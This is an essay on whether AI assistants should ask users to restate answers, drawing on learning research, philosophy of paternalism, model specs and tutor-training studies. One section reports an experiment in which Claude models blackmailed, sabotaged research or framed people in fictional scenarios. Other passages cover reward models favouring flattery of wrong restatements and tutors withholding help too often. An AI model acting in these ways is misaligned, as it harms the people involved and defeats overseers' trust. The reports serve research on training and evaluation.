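There are reasons to understand a proof besides catching errors. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call this "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians discussed and simplified over many years until a student could learn them.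 The signatories fear that a flood of results will disrupt this process. They also point out that years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as to produce answers.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks interpreting an AI system's output may take a whole community, as interpreting some human work already does.

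Nguyen is right that no individual needs to understand everything, but a community understands a proof only if its members each understand some of it, and they have less reason to do that work once the proof has been checked. Understanding also matters for practical uses. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) notes that engineers who want to use a theorem about communication or data compression often need the ideas behind it to adapt them to real equipment.

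According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, already checks AI-written mathematics by trying to break the argument, tracing its sources, and rewriting it in his own words. A beginner who only did the rewriting would get much less from it, because Hairer has the skill to notice when a step doesn't work and combines rewriting with other checks.

### Reading less, or losing control

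In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer ezyang describes junior colleagues who asked how to get better at reading code because their AI agents produced so much of it. ezyang advised directing the agents more closely, by making them justify anything that looks odd and insisting that they do things your way. Programmers rarely complain about reading code they have just written, and code that an agent writes under close direction feels much the same.

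Despite the title, the programmer still understands the code, because they made the decisions in it. ezyang also tells beginners to read every edit for a while. For someone who can already program, steering the AI is probably better than restating its answers, because it also improves the product. Beginners often can't steer well, since they don't yet know how they want the code to look.

A programmer can steer one or two agents by making the important decisions, but can't do this for hundreds that work through the night. At that scale, people can only set goals, choose tests and look closely at a few of the results. Asking them to restate answers could still help them understand the goals, the tests and those few results, but not the rest of the results.

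In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could eventually lose control over their own future as AI systems take over more of what people now do. Governments, companies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If they rely more on AI systems instead, they have less need to respond to what people want. Their decisions may also become too complicated for citizens to follow, which makes it harder to object to changes or even notice them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because each step can look like a sensible way to save time or money.

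Steering and this warning are compatible up to a point. A programmer who reads less code but still makes every important decision has given up little control. The danger is that people stop making the decisions too. The two cases can look alike because the person approves work they haven't read in both, but asking them what they decided and why would show the difference.

But Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that people will lose the power to influence institutions, and understanding doesn't restore that power. A citizen who can explain how an AI system set their taxes may still have no way to change the decision. Asking people to restate answers could at most help them use whatever power they still have.

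## Should an assistant insist when the user only wants the answer?

A user who declines a suggestion to restate an answer loses only a few seconds. Insisting is harder to justify, because the assistant withholds something an adult has asked for, and there is still little evidence that restating helps. Whether the assistant may insist depends on whose interests are at stake and who made restating a requirement.

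### Why users might be glad of a push

People often misjudge what helps them learn, as did the students who expected rereading to work better than recall. The best-known classroom evidence comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019). Almost 150 Harvard undergraduates in introductory physics took part over two semesters. For one session, the researchers randomly assigned half of a class to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved a set of problems. The other half got the same handout but tried the problems in small groups before the instructor went through the solutions. The halves swapped for the next topic.

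After each session, students took a test and rated statements about their learning. One statement, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, was "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after trying the problems themselves than after a lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A good lecture is easy to follow, and students seem to have mistaken that ease for learning.

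An assistant's answer is also easy to follow, so a user who calls a request to restate it a waste of time may be wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that restating helps, because these students worked on the problems before they saw the solutions. The researchers didn't test less prepared students but, according to The Teaching Professor, expect similar results among them, since the psychology isn't specific to physics.

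Liu and colleagues compare an assistant to a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions. A good mentor eventually stops and talks to the student about learning to work alone, while current assistants rarely refuse to help. But a mentor and student have agreed that one will teach the other. A colleague who asks for a spreadsheet formula has made no such agreement, and would be irritated to get a quiz with every request.

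Perhaps many users would approve of being pushed if they thought about it calmly. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1972 that parents may restrict a child partly because of what the child will later welcome. Adults sometimes restrict themselves, for instance by giving a friend their car keys before a party. A user who turns on a study mode does something similar, and the assistant can then be quite persistent without overruling the user.

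It's much riskier for an assistant to assume that a user would approve. Later approval is weak evidence too, because people tend to value things they have put effort into, and a survey of users who stayed leaves out those who gave up in annoyance.

The argument changes when the user's ignorance harms other people. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could hardly say that what they understood was their own business, because a client and a court were relying on them. However, they needed to look the cases up rather than restate them, since anyone can summarise an invented case.

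### Why users might object

Adults can reasonably decide not to learn something. A tenant who needs to translate one letter from a foreign landlord doesn't have to study the grammar and may have better things to do with the time.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) argues that refusing to help someone can be paternalistic, even if it doesn't restrict their freedom because they have no right to the help. Her example is someone who won't help a friend build shelves because the friend relies on other people too much. The friend is entitled to decide whom to ask for help, and the person refusing substitutes their own judgement for the friend's. An explanation gate does much the same if its designers mean to make users more self-reliant.

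Insisting can also be insulting. The philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong largely because it treats adults as unable to look after their own interests. A pharmacist who asks about a new drug and is then quizzed on the answer may well feel talked down to. Clinicians soften teach-back by saying that they are checking their own explanation, but an assistant can't credibly say this if it won't continue until the user's reply passes.

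Someone with dyslexia, a hand tremor, or language difficulties after a stroke might need ten minutes to write two sentences, and a model that grades the reply may mark awkward wording as poor understanding. In 2023, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for websites, added a rule to its accessibility guidelines that websites shouldn't make people remember something or solve a puzzle to log in unless they offer help or another way in. The rule covers only logins, but the same people would struggle if an assistant required them to explain an answer before continuing. An assistant should let users speak, draw, or show what they would do with the answer.

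Users who dislike a requirement can also leave. Many participants found Sankaranarayanan's gate annoying, and outside an experiment they could have opened another assistant in seconds. If restating helps everyone who does it equally, and 30% of users would accept an offer to restate, then a requirement does more good only if more than 30% stay and answer honestly. Those who leave also lose the assistant's other benefits. Companies that compete for customers therefore have little reason to require restatements, but a school or an employer can choose the software and keep the requirement.

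### Correcting means without overriding ends

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict adults to protect others, but not for their own good. In his example, an official may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there's no time to warn him, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the danger is uncertain, the official should warn him and let him choose.

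The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly separates paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satnav that suggests a faster route corrects the driver's means, but it would override the driver's ends if it picked a different destination. A student who wants to pass Friday's exam and thinks reading six solutions will be enough is wrong about the means, so telling them that recall works better respects their aim. Another student may only want to hand in the homework and go out, and making them restate each solution replaces their aim with the assistant's.

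The distinction is hard to draw because people want several things at once. The student with the exam also wants to sleep, and memory experiments can't establish how much sleep a better grade is worth. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a complete set of true preferences, hidden by their mistakes, that planners could uncover. If he is right, an assistant shouldn't guess what a wiser version of the user would want. It can more safely rely on what the user has said, such as the date of the exam.

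Even when users are clearly mistaken about how to reach their own goals, an assistant isn't justified in requiring them to restate an answer, because it nearly always has time to warn them. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that struggling is a sign of deep learning. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, students can also discover this over a semester, though they may learn less in the first weeks. An assistant has much less time than a teacher to win people over. It could say, "You'll probably remember this better on Friday if you try it from memory now," and accept a refusal.

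An offer like this, unlike a gate, is a nudge in the sense that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008, because it steers people without removing options or making any of them hard to choose. But many successful nudges rely on people doing nothing. Employees whose company automatically enrols them in a pension save if they do nothing, whereas a user who ignores an offer hasn't restated anything.

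Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call measures that build people's skills so that they can choose better themselves "boosts". Boosts need people's cooperation, and so does restating, since users who resent being required to restate an answer can paste in text instead.

### When two minutes pay off

Suppose restating an answer takes two minutes and saves 30 minutes if the user needs the knowledge later. If *p* is the chance that they will need it, the request saves time on average when

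30*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/30 ≈ 6.7%.

Someone who asks 20 questions in a day and later needs two of the answers, or 10%, is above this threshold. Restating all 20 would take 40 minutes and save 60 if restating always made the difference between knowing the answer and not knowing it. If it does so only half the time, restating takes the same 40 minutes and saves 30.

The table shows how likely it must be that the user will need the knowledge for a two-minute request to break even.

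| Time saved if the user needs the knowledge | Restating always makes the difference | Half the time | A quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 minutes | 67% | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |

Everyday questions probably belong in the bottom row, because a user who forgets an answer can ask again. Saving 30 minutes is more realistic when the assistant won't be available or asking again would take too long, as in an exam or a client meeting.

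Offering takes far less of the user's time than insisting. If users need five seconds to read and dismiss an offer, 20 offers a day take under two minutes. Users can also often estimate *p* better than the assistant, because they know things it doesn't, such as whether they have a meeting tomorrow.

Users will sometimes refuse to restate an answer when they shouldn't, because they underestimate how much it would help. But the loss is usually small, which makes it a weak reason to override an adult's decision. For example, if restating takes two minutes and always saves 30 minutes when the user needs the knowledge later, a user with a 20% chance of needing it loses four minutes on average by refusing (0.2 × 30 − 2).

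None of this includes harm to other people. When a misunderstanding could injure someone, it is worth taking two minutes to restate the answer even if the chance of injury is tiny, provided that restating makes the injury less likely.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if it's the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

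This implies that Claude should not ask for restatements by default, but may when a user says, for instance, that they are learning Python. It is more debatable when Claude should infer that a user is trying to learn. A user who pastes in the ninth exercise from a problem set is probably supposed to be learning something, even if they never mention it.

Other passages support offering the exercise rather than requiring it when the user only wants the answer. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object, but should then try to do it the user's way. Askell and colleagues see supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care, and paternalism as disrespectful. They also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so caution alone doesn't justify requiring users to restate an answer.

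Claude can answer a question without asking the user to restate the answer and still meet its top priority, being safe, because this doesn't undermine appropriate checks on AI. Anthropic defines safety partly in terms of human oversight, but the constitution requires only that Claude not undermine such checks, for example by resisting an instruction to stop.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has human agency as one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Asking users to restate an answer may help them understand it, but requiring them to do so takes away a choice.

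Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism "or worse". The model may help users reflect, for example by pointing out that they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if they had already made a choice that it only expects them to make. By this standard, an assistant may invite users to restate an answer, but it should not require them to do so on the grounds that they would probably approve later.

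Anthropic uses people's considered approval to judge whether their reliance on AI is acceptable, while OpenAI limits what a model may do with its guess about that approval. Both approaches usually lead to an offer the user can refuse. Neither company gives much guidance on harder cases, such as a student who wants the ninth answer at midnight. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers. The angry email may be one of them, since few people mind a brief warning before they do something they can't undo.

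Both companies let a business that builds on their models set stricter rules. Claude should generally follow a business's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints but not solutions. When the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the developer's instructions take precedence. Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged in the current version. A school could therefore have its assistant ask pupils to restate answers, without letting them turn this off.

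Users have more say in ordinary ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so the assistant should normally comply when a user says "just give me the answer". OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

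### Four policies for four users

An assistant could require restatements, offer once and then drop the subject, ask only if the user has invited it to, or never ask. The best policy differs from user to user.

| | Never ask | Ask if invited | Offer once | Require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student preparing for an exam | May leave them overconfident | Misses those who don't know they need it | Best default | Only if the school decides |
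| Hurried professional | Best for routine questions | Good, but few will think of it | Useful if they must explain the answer to others | Likely to drive them away |
| Person in distress | Best default | Fine | Better left until later | Cruel, and possibly dangerous |
| Person signing off safety-critical work | Leaves others exposed | Misses careless people | Easy to skip under pressure | Best, if the employer or regulator decides |

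Whether an assistant should insist that a student restate an answer depends partly on the student's age. Mill excluded children from his principle, and teachers already make pupils show their working. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs. A school can reasonably insist on restatements in its own software, but an adult at an evening class is entitled to refuse them, like any other adult.

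The assistant should connect the offer to something the hurried professional already wants. A consultant presenting the screening figures tomorrow wants to get through the meeting, so the assistant could say, "Someone may ask why most of the positive results are wrong. Do you want to practise explaining it?" If the consultant says no, the assistant should not bring it up again in that conversation.

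Someone whose mother has just had a positive result on the same test needs to know that the chance of disease is about 9% and what happens next. Asking them to explain why false alarms outnumber true ones would be unkind, and they might close the window before they learn about the follow-up test. The one exception is when a frightened person has to follow an instruction straight away, such as how much medicine to give a child. The assistant can then ask them to repeat the dose, as a pilot reads back a clearance, to catch a dangerous mistake rather than to teach them.

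Requiring people who sign off safety-critical work to restate an answer, such as an engineer approving a crane lift plan, isn't really paternalistic. On Dworkin's definition, an interference is paternalistic only if it is meant to benefit the person it restricts, and this one is meant to protect the people under the crane. But an assistant should not make such a rule by itself, because an employer or regulator can consult the engineers, provide alternatives to writing, allow exceptions in an emergency, and be held accountable for the results.

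The engineer should have to name the plan's weakest assumption instead of restating the plan, and a second engineer, not the assistant, should judge the reply.

A requirement like this could also be used unfairly against the engineer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. After an accident, a company could use the engineer's explanation as proof that the engineer understood the plan, even if the engineer had ten minutes to check work that needed a day. An employer that demands an explanation should therefore give the engineer enough time to check the plan and the authority to refuse to sign it.

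## How could a model be trained to ask at the right moments?

A company could fit the policy on one page. The assistant would invite users to restate an answer if they want to learn or will have to explain it, let them decline, and not ask other users. Getting a model to follow this policy is harder, because the usual way of training assistants favours answering and then stopping.

### Why approval favours plain answers

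Most companies train assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater sees two replies to the screening question. Both explain why only 9% of positive results are correct, but one then asks the rater to explain why in their own words. The rater judges both replies immediately, when the request has taken some effort and any benefit is days away. People also judge their own learning badly. The Harvard students, for example, rated the more effective physics sessions lower. And a hired rater doesn't need to understand screening tests next week, so the request only gives them extra work.

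Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) argue in *TeachLM* that this kind of training teaches models to please users and spare them effort. They add that companies tell annotators to make replies as complete as possible in as few turns as possible, which leaves almost no room for a restatement request. They don't test the argument, and two of the three work for Polygence, which sells one-to-one human tutoring. But in *LearnLM*, Google's team (2024) also described AI systems as "tuned to present information by default", and Google had no such commercial reason to say so.

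Part of the problem is who rates the model's responses, and when. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025) quotes an educator's complaint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers", which a user in a hurry might have liked. A company could collect ratings from teachers, or ask users to rate the response again after a week. However, a teacher who reads a transcript may reward good teaching even when the user didn't want a lesson.

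### Telling the model to ask

The easiest alternative is to leave the model as it is and add instructions, as OpenAI did with study mode. It chose this approach because it could revise the instructions quickly as students gave feedback, even though this meant accepting "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

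Perczel and colleagues spent months revising the instructions for an earlier product, a project tutor built on GPT-4, but it still didn't reliably vary how many questions it asked or where it put them. An assistant that asks for restatements would need to do both. They also tried the study modes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in dozens of conversations, and found that all three gave away answers and tended to offer multiple-choice questions instead of open ones. These were informal tests of 2025 models by people with a rival product. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges found that ChatGPT, running a small model, gave an immediate solution in 21.3% of cases and partly did so in another 32.7%.

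Models can also stop following instructions as a conversation goes on. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models acted as Spanish tutors. The researchers had told the models to keep to a learner's level, but they drifted away from it in long conversations. Learners also press tutors for answers. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange from a Python course in which a student asked for a hint, then whether "if" was the right command, and then for the answer. The tutor didn't give the answer and asked what the student had tried.

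More recent results look much better. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of Gemini's Guided Learning with 1,763 secondary students. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students who used it gained 0.258 standard deviations more in maths than the control group, and those who were already stronger gained most. Requests for solutions fell from 25% of users' questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Google was testing its own product, in lessons that teachers had designed. It had also already trained Gemini itself to teach, so the trial doesn't show that instructions alone are enough.

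Asking a question in three out of four messages suits a maths lesson, but it would be maddening for the tenant who needs one letter translated. A study mode avoids this problem because the student or the school has already decided that it is time to learn, whereas an ordinary assistant has to decide that itself.

### Teaching the reasons

A company can instead train the model on written principles and example conversations. The most informative experiments on this method studied behavior far more serious than restatement requests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional scenarios where this served the model's goal.

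Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but this cut the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model Anthropic used for human preferences worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. When the assistant in the transcripts also gave its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts brought it to about 1%.

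Training on a set one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced the same improvement. The set's quality depended on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

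However, training on scenarios like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, warned in December 2026 that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations. That is consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since some of the training they studied carried over and some didn't. Nobody can yet tell in advance whether training on a new set of examples will carry over.

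If restatement requests work the same way, training on thousands of conversations that end with "Can you say that in your own words?" would mostly teach the model to say that sentence. The examples should give the reason for asking, such as "Your exam is on Friday, so do you want to try this from memory?" They should also include conversations where the assistant doesn't ask, because the user's mother has just had a positive test result or because the user has already explained the point. Pairs of conversations could differ only in whether the user has a deadline in ten minutes or an exam, so that the model has to attend to that detail.

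The LearnLM team began each example conversation in their training data with an instruction that described the teaching in it. They found that vague instructions did harm because the model learned to ignore them. An instruction such as "Encourage learning where appropriate" is probably too vague.

But all this is an inference from experiments on blackmail, which is wrong for every user. Whether it is right to ask for a restatement depends on the person. The model therefore has to learn when to ask, and examples of good behaviour in maths and programming may not teach it when to ask in medicine or law.

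### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different replies, and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. This doesn't require a perfect reply to copy, but choosing the reward is difficult.

The LearnLM team still used human raters, but asked them to judge how well each reply followed a teaching instruction rather than which reply they liked. Training on these judgements worked much better than training on example conversations alone, because the judgements captured subtle differences in how a model follows an instruction over a long conversation. Education experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was built on. However, they were reading conversations in which other experts had pretended to be students, so the comparison could not measure learning.

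*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a later trial with 165 real students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The students got help after answering a maths question wrong. Those who had chatted with LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could plausibly be from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. Tutors also checked every message LearnLM drafted, so the trial didn't test LearnLM without supervision.

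Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did without human raters altogether. They trained a small tutor model as follows:

1. A second model plays a student who has a hard maths problem. In half of the conversations the student begins with an attempt, which may be wrong, and in the other half the tutor begins.
2. Tutor and student talk for up to 16 turns.
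3. The student model then answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is the solve rate, *s*.
4. A third model judges whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether it was helpful. If every judgement is favourable, *p* = 1. Otherwise *p* = 0.
5. The tutor's reward for the whole conversation is

   *r* = *s* + (*p* − 1)λ,

   so an unfavourable judgement costs it λ.
6. The tutor has eight conversations about each problem, and training makes the turns in the better ones more likely.

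Suppose giving the solution away leads to a solve rate of 0.9 and giving hints to 0.6. With λ = 0, the tutor gets a higher reward for giving the solution away. With λ = 0.5, that reward falls to 0.4 while the reward for hints stays at 0.6, so the tutor learns to give hints. The results on 500 new problems broadly follow this pattern.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
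|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, but the simulated student could solve only slightly more problems afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues think LearnLM may withhold direct help too often when a student needs it.

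The test in step 3 is weaker than an unaided test given to a person, because the student model can still see the whole conversation and copy a solution that the tutor has given. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only one simulated student and no real ones, and they note that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better.

Other researchers have since tried to tie the reward more closely to learning. Adak and colleagues describe one tutor whose reward includes the chance that the student's next answer will be correct, and another that simulates how the rest of the conversation might go. *PEARL* (2026) trains tutors with a simulated student that researchers can control more precisely. But Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 tutoring studies and found that only ten measured what people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

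In a large trial, Chung and colleagues gave everyone in a five-month Python course the same chatbot. For some students, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose how hard the next practice problem should be, while the others got a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students analysed, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam. An assistant could use reinforcement learning in a similar way to choose when to ask for a restatement, without changing how it words its answers.

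### A reward that counts the user's time

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward includes no cost for the student's time or for help the student didn't want. That is reasonable in a maths lesson but not in an everyday assistant. A fuller reward for one conversation could be

*R* = *aH* + *bG* − *cT* − *dU*,

where *H* is how well the assistant helped with the task (from 0 to 1), *G* is the gain on a later unaided test, *T* is the user's time in minutes, and *U* is the number of unwanted requests. The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set how much each of these matters.

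Suppose one policy only explains the answer to the screening question, while another explains it and then asks the user why most of the positives are wrong. A week later, users take the unaided test, which is a new screening problem with a different disease rate. Suppose 30% of users could have solved it beforehand, 50% can after the explanation alone, and 65% can after restating the explanation. These numbers are invented, but the 15-point difference is close to the average benefit of explaining something yourself over reading an explanation. Suppose also that 30% of users didn't want to be asked, and that *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 0.5.

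| | Explain and stop | Explain, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task help, *H* | 1 | 1 |
| Gain on the later test, *G* | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Minutes, *T* | 1 | 3 |
| Unwanted requests per user, *U* | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reward if *c* = 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| Reward if *c* = 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

Asking ranks above not asking at the lower weight on time, but below it at the higher one. The ranking reverses at *c* = 0.225, where a minute of the user's time counts as much as 5.6 percentage points on the later test. A student with an exam on Friday might well give up a minute for that gain, but a consultant between meetings probably wouldn't.

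*G* is the hardest term to measure, since a company can't test everyone a week later. The company could randomly vary whether the assistant asks, invite users to a short test the following week, and train a model on the results to predict who gains. People who accept a test are probably more eager to learn, so the model would overestimate the gain for everyone else.

### How the training could go wrong

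Suppose half of users have the lower weight on time and half the higher, and the other numbers stay the same. Asking everyone earns 1.65 on average and asking no one earns 1.60, so a model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to ask everyone. If it asked only the users with the lower weight, it would earn 1.725 on average.

In the UK trial, the researchers told LearnLM to guide students with questions, and it kept asking them after they had stopped being useful. The supervising tutors edited about a quarter of its messages, and 44.3% of those edits, or about one message in nine overall, adjusted the pace so as not to exasperate the student. One tutor described LearnLM trying to dig deeper into a correct answer while the child was thinking, "Can I go now?"

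If the reward counts restatements that the assistant accepts, the assistant can raise its reward by accepting poor ones. User ratings would also encourage this, because people like to hear that they are right. The assistant would then say "Well done" to the user who confused the two nines in the screening example. This risk is inferred from how such a reward works, not from an experiment. One remedy is to include restatements with known mistakes in the training and reward the model for finding them. The training would also need correct restatements in clumsy English, or the model might learn to reject anything badly written.

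**Rewarding length.** Perczel and colleagues count it as progress that the tutor they trained doubled students' share of the talking and made conversations 50% longer. Better teaching could explain both changes, but so could a confusing tutor. Long conversations are also harder to score: *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites evidence that reward models and AI judges become much less accurate as interactions get longer. A bias toward length isn't inevitable, since the LearnLM team found no clear link between the length of replies and experts' opinion of them. Penalizing the model for taking up the user's time also helps, as long as the penalty is large enough to matter.

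**Simulated students who learn unlike people.** A tutor trained on a simulated student learns to teach that student, who may not behave like a real one. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to imitate particular chess players, and it chose the real player's move only 23% of the time. Their own simulator, trained on players' records, did so 51% of the time. They then trained a chess tutor with each simulator. Experienced players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of replies from the tutor trained with the more accurate simulator, compared with 71.6% for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for one with no reinforcement learning. But the best tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, so the more accurate simulator may not be the reason it did better.

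Yang and colleagues also count it as a strength that their simulated players switch to the right move after 91% of explanations. For chess and maths, a model wrote those explanations for the experiment, and no real player or student had responded to them. A simulator designed to reach 100% on this measure would produce students who learn from every explanation, so a tutor trained on it would get little practice at noticing bad ones. Teachers quoted by Adak and colleagues complain that simulated students are unrealistically attentive. Simulated students also don't get bored and close the window. A company can therefore use them to practise wording a request, but it needs real users to learn how often the request makes people leave.

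### Working out who wants to learn

Looking for homework would miss most of the people who want to learn. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude from two weeks in spring 2026. In about 70%, the user was trying to learn or understand something. Claude taught in two-thirds of these, but only 15% of the teaching conversations were about academic work, compared with 18% each for health and lifestyle and for software. Claude taught mainly through step-by-step guidance, explanation or a mixture of methods in 91% of the teaching conversations, so it taught mainly by asking questions in under 9%.

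These figures overstate the demand for restatement requests. "Trying to learn" includes anyone who wants to know something, and a person who asks what a rash might be doesn't necessarily want to recognise the next one unaided. The labels are also uncertain, because the labelling model at first agreed with the researchers only 56% of the time on a small sample, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on every conversation in that same sample.

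How a user asks is more informative than the subject they ask about. Chung and colleagues had a model read students' conversations and separate students who just wanted the answer from those who wanted to understand the idea. One student in the second group, for example, asked what a line of code did and how two similar commands differed. The algorithm combined the quality of these conversations with the number of serious attempts at each problem to estimate how much a student knew. But everyone in the course had signed up to learn Python. In an ordinary conversation, a student avoiding work and a professional with no reason to do that work can ask for the answer in exactly the same words.

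In that case, the assistant should ask the user outright: "Do you just need the figure, or do you want to be able to work it out yourself?" The invented rewards show when this is worth doing. Asking for a restatement gains 0.25 if the user has time to learn and loses 0.15 if not. If the assistant can't ask which it is, it should request a restatement when the chance *q* that the user has time to learn satisfies

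0.25*q* > 0.15(1 − *q*), or *q* > 37.5%.

Now suppose that the direct question carries a penalty of 0.03, slightly more than the penalty for taking five seconds of a busy user's time. If *q* is below 37.5%, the assistant would otherwise stay silent, so the question is worth asking when 0.25*q* > 0.03, or *q* > 12%. If *q* is above 37.5%, the assistant would otherwise request a restatement, so the question is worth asking when 0.15(1 − *q*) > 0.03, or *q* < 80%. The assistant should therefore just answer when it is fairly sure the user only wants the answer, offer the restatement exercise when it is fairly sure the user wants to learn, and ask the direct question otherwise.

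That range is wide because the question takes so little effort to answer, which remains true only if the assistant remembers the reply. A user who says "just the figure" about a screening test shouldn't have to say it again two messages later, though the same person may want to learn, not just get an answer, when asking about Python next month. With users' permission, a company could also train on these replies. In them, users say directly whether a request to restate would have been welcome, which is better evidence for the *U* in the reward than a guess from how quickly someone closed the window.

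## How can one tell whether it works?

A company that has trained its assistant to ask for restatements has to check whether the assistant asks the right users, whether their restatements show understanding, and whether those users can later do more without the assistant. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next, because an assistant can ask at the right moment but accept a copied sentence, and a user can restate an answer accurately but forget it within days.

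### Does the assistant ask the right people?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest existing tests. It measures six ways an assistant can help people stay in control of their own decisions, including encouraging them to learn. For each, a model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. In the learning tests, the user is typically a student with a question about coursework. A second model marked each reply out of 10, taking off 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for a method the user could follow without thinking, and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

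The 25 models tested averaged 33.5% on encouraging learning. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 62.0%, and GPT-5 got 42.9%. Most replies explained the problem step by step and then stated the answer. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

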